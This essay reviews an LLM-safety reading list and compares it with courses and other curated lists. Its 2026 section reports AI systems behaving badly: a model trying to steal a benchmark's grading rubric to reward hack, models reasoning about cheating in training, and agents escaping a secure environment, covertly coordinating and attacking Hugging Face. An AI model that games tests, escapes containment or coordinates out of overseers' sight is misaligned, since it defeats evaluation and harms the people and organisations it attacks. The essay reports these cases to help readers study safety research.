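The omission of interpretability is harder to excuse, because Zhou works on it himself and could easily have chosen a few papers. The lack of papers on reward hacking is another serious gap. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended, for example by tampering with the test. TruthfulQA, the one entry related to that lecture, is a poor substitute, because a model can repeat a common falsehood without trying to deceive.

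The course has since moved further from the list. According to Barak's blog, Windows on Theory (2026), the first six lectures of autumn 2026 were an introduction followed by cyber capabilities, training, self-improvement, economics and reward hacking. None of these five topics has a category on Zhou's front page. Carlini returned, this time to speak about cyber capabilities. Reward hacking had shared a lecture with scheming the year before, but was now a main subject of a lecture by John Schulman, a co-author of OpenAI's paper on following instructions.

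Other courses also cover subjects that have no category on the front page. The Fields Academy course devotes a week to mathematical models of agency, including why a system might seek power or resist correction. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026, starts with the question of whose preferences should count when developers train models on feedback from people who disagree with each other, which is also missing from the front page.

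### What the front page misses from 2026

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites. The front page lists only one paper specifically about them, OpenAI's on governance from December 2023. A reader who stopped at the front page would not learn how much trouble agents have caused since.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, collects many examples. In one, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark. The model tried several elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software. This finding doesn't show how often the model cheats in ordinary use, but it does show that a high score can be worthless unless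 someone checks how the model got it.

MIRI also reproduces passages in which OpenAI models reason in writing, during training, about whether to cheat. One passage includes the words "This hack can satisfy the test." Researchers monitor models' written reasoning because passages like this can reveal a plan that doesn't show in the finished answer. This monitoring only works if the model writes its plan down. The list's front page has nothing on the method.

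The third example is an actual attack from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an internal environment that was supposed to be secure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from inside a test environment.

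The list's newest paper is from May 2024, so it could not include these findings. But the front page also does little to prepare a beginner for them. In most of its papers on attacks and privacy, a person attacks a model to get forbidden answers or extract someone's data. In all three of these examples, the model misbehaves without anyone tricking it.

The test datasets have the same limitation. The three on the front page measure toxic or false text, but by September 2026 there was a benchmark for how often models cheat on tasks, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

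### A reading route in four steps

A beginner can still get a decent start from the front page by taking four of its entries in this order and adding newer material to each.

1. **JailBreak & Attacks:** Andrej Karpathy's introductory talk. Zhou sends readers to minute 45:45, but a beginner should watch from the start, because the earlier part explains how language models work. The talk is from November 2023, so it needs a newer account of models that reason at length before they answer. Barak assigns a 2025 paper on one of these, DeepSeek-R1.
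2. **Security & Discussion:** OpenAI's paper on following instructions. It explains how human feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Week 2* is useful here for why better feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, and *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), also on Barak's reading list, for a later training method.
3. **Security & Discussion again:** *Jailbroken*, on why safety training fails. From outside the list, the reader needs something on prompt injection against agents and on current defences, since neither of the front page's two defence papers is newer than 2022.
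4. **AI Safety & Security Discussions:** the *Science* article on extreme risks. It covers the widest range of dangers, but readers should pair it with recent news. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, where Hiscott and her colleagues write, assumes no technical background.

The route leaves out privacy, datasets and most of the jailbreak papers, which are better left for later, for people who find they like the subject. Reading alone may not be enough for anyone who wants to do research. In each of Barak's lectures, a group of students presents a small experiment they have run on the subject, and he reports in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that this works well.

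### Other lists

Experienced researchers have less use for the front page because they need to find recent papers on a narrow subject. For this, Awesome-LM-SSP is the strongest competitor to Zhou's subtopic files. Around January 2026 it had 2,352 papers in 25 categories, including 530 on jailbreaks, 145 on alignment and 132 on agents. Zhou's list has no category for alignment or agents. Awesome-LM-SSP's organisers collect papers by hand and label them by type of model and by features such as whether they present a benchmark or a defence. They also keep all the papers in a spreadsheet that readers can search at once, which is difficult with Zhou's separate files.

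Even so, Awesome-LM-SSP has no category for interpretability or reward hacking. It covers security, privacy, and safety in the sense of jailbreaks, toxic output and false statements. Zhou's list has much the same focus, so some of its gaps are typical of this kind of list. Awesome-LM-SSP is also far from complete, given Chu and colleagues' estimate of nearly 50,000 papers by late 2024.

Chawin Sitawarin's llm-sp is a more personal list of papers on the security and privacy of language models. He collects them for his own research and updates the list when he has the willpower. Symbols show which papers are surveys, which present datasets and which test commercial models. A star means he likes a paper, and he warns readers not to take it as a measure of quality. His Notion page is more current than the copy on GitHub.

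For datasets, the most careful selection is SafetyPrompts.com. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection process. A dataset had to consist of text, be free to download from GitHub or Hugging Face, and deal explicitly with safety. Two of the researchers reviewed each candidate, and the team published a list of the datasets it rejected, with reasons. The team selected 144 datasets dating from June 2018 to 17 December 2024.

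Zhou's selection is older than most of SafetyPrompts.com, where 102 of the 144 datasets came out in 2023 or 2024. The three datasets on his front page date from 2020 to 2022. He also has no category for social bias, such as prejudice about gender or race, which 33 of the SafetyPrompts.com datasets test for. But 113 of the datasets on SafetyPrompts.com are only in English, and Röttger and colleagues expect that they missed some.

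*Safety at Scale* is a survey of research on large models. In its GitHub list, *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*, xingjunm explains that the researchers searched by keyword for each type of model and threat, then removed papers that were not technical or not about safety, which left 390. The survey covers six types of model, including image generators and agents, and discusses defences straight after the attacks they address, whereas Zhou separates the two. It also puts *Jailbroken* under jailbreak attacks, where a beginner would look for it. However, it leaves out governance, and its last planned revision was in August 2025.

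| Resource | How entries get in | Size and scope | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's front page | One person's choice | 21 papers, mostly on language models | A first look, especially at jailbreaks and memorization |
| Awesome-LM-SSP | Organisers collect by hand and take suggestions | 2,352 papers around January 2026 | Finding papers on a narrow subject |
| llm-sp | Sitawarin adds what he reads | Security and privacy of language models | A specialist's opinion |
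| SafetyPrompts.com | Published criteria and two reviewers | 144 datasets up to December 2024 | Choosing a test for a model |
| *Safety at Scale* | Keyword search, then filtering by hand | 390 technical papers | A structured account of attacks and defences |

### Is a short, informal list good enough?

There is a good case for lists like Zhou's. One person can run them in spare time, and a short page is less likely to put a beginner off than 530 papers on jailbreaks. Collections made with formal methods can also go out of date. *Safety at Scale* probably won't change much again, and the review by Röttger and colleagues stops in December 2024, though they plan to keep updating the website.

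Informal selection can also work well. Röttger and colleagues decided against a keyword search because it returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets that never mention "safety". They started with 44 datasets they already knew and got 51 more by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit. Together these made up about two thirds of the final collection. They found the remaining 49 only by going through the references of the papers they had. Someone who relies on memory and suggestions alone, as Zhou may well do, could miss a similar share.

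A well-chosen classic also stays useful for years. Barak assigned OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions in 2025, and it was still on Roth's reading list in autumn 2026, four years after it came out.

The argument against using the list as an introduction is that beginners can't see what is missing. A specialist will notice that Zhou's front page has nothing on interpretability and look elsewhere, but a newcomer is more likely to conclude that the subject doesn't matter much, especially when the list is short. Five papers on privacy and none on reward hacking look like a judgement about importance, when they may only reflect what Zhou happened to be reading in 2023.

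Zhou could fix much of this without making the list longer. He has already promised a brief introduction to each item. Adding a sentence to the front page on why each of the 21 papers is there, and a note of the main subjects he leaves out, would help a beginner far more than adding another hundred links.
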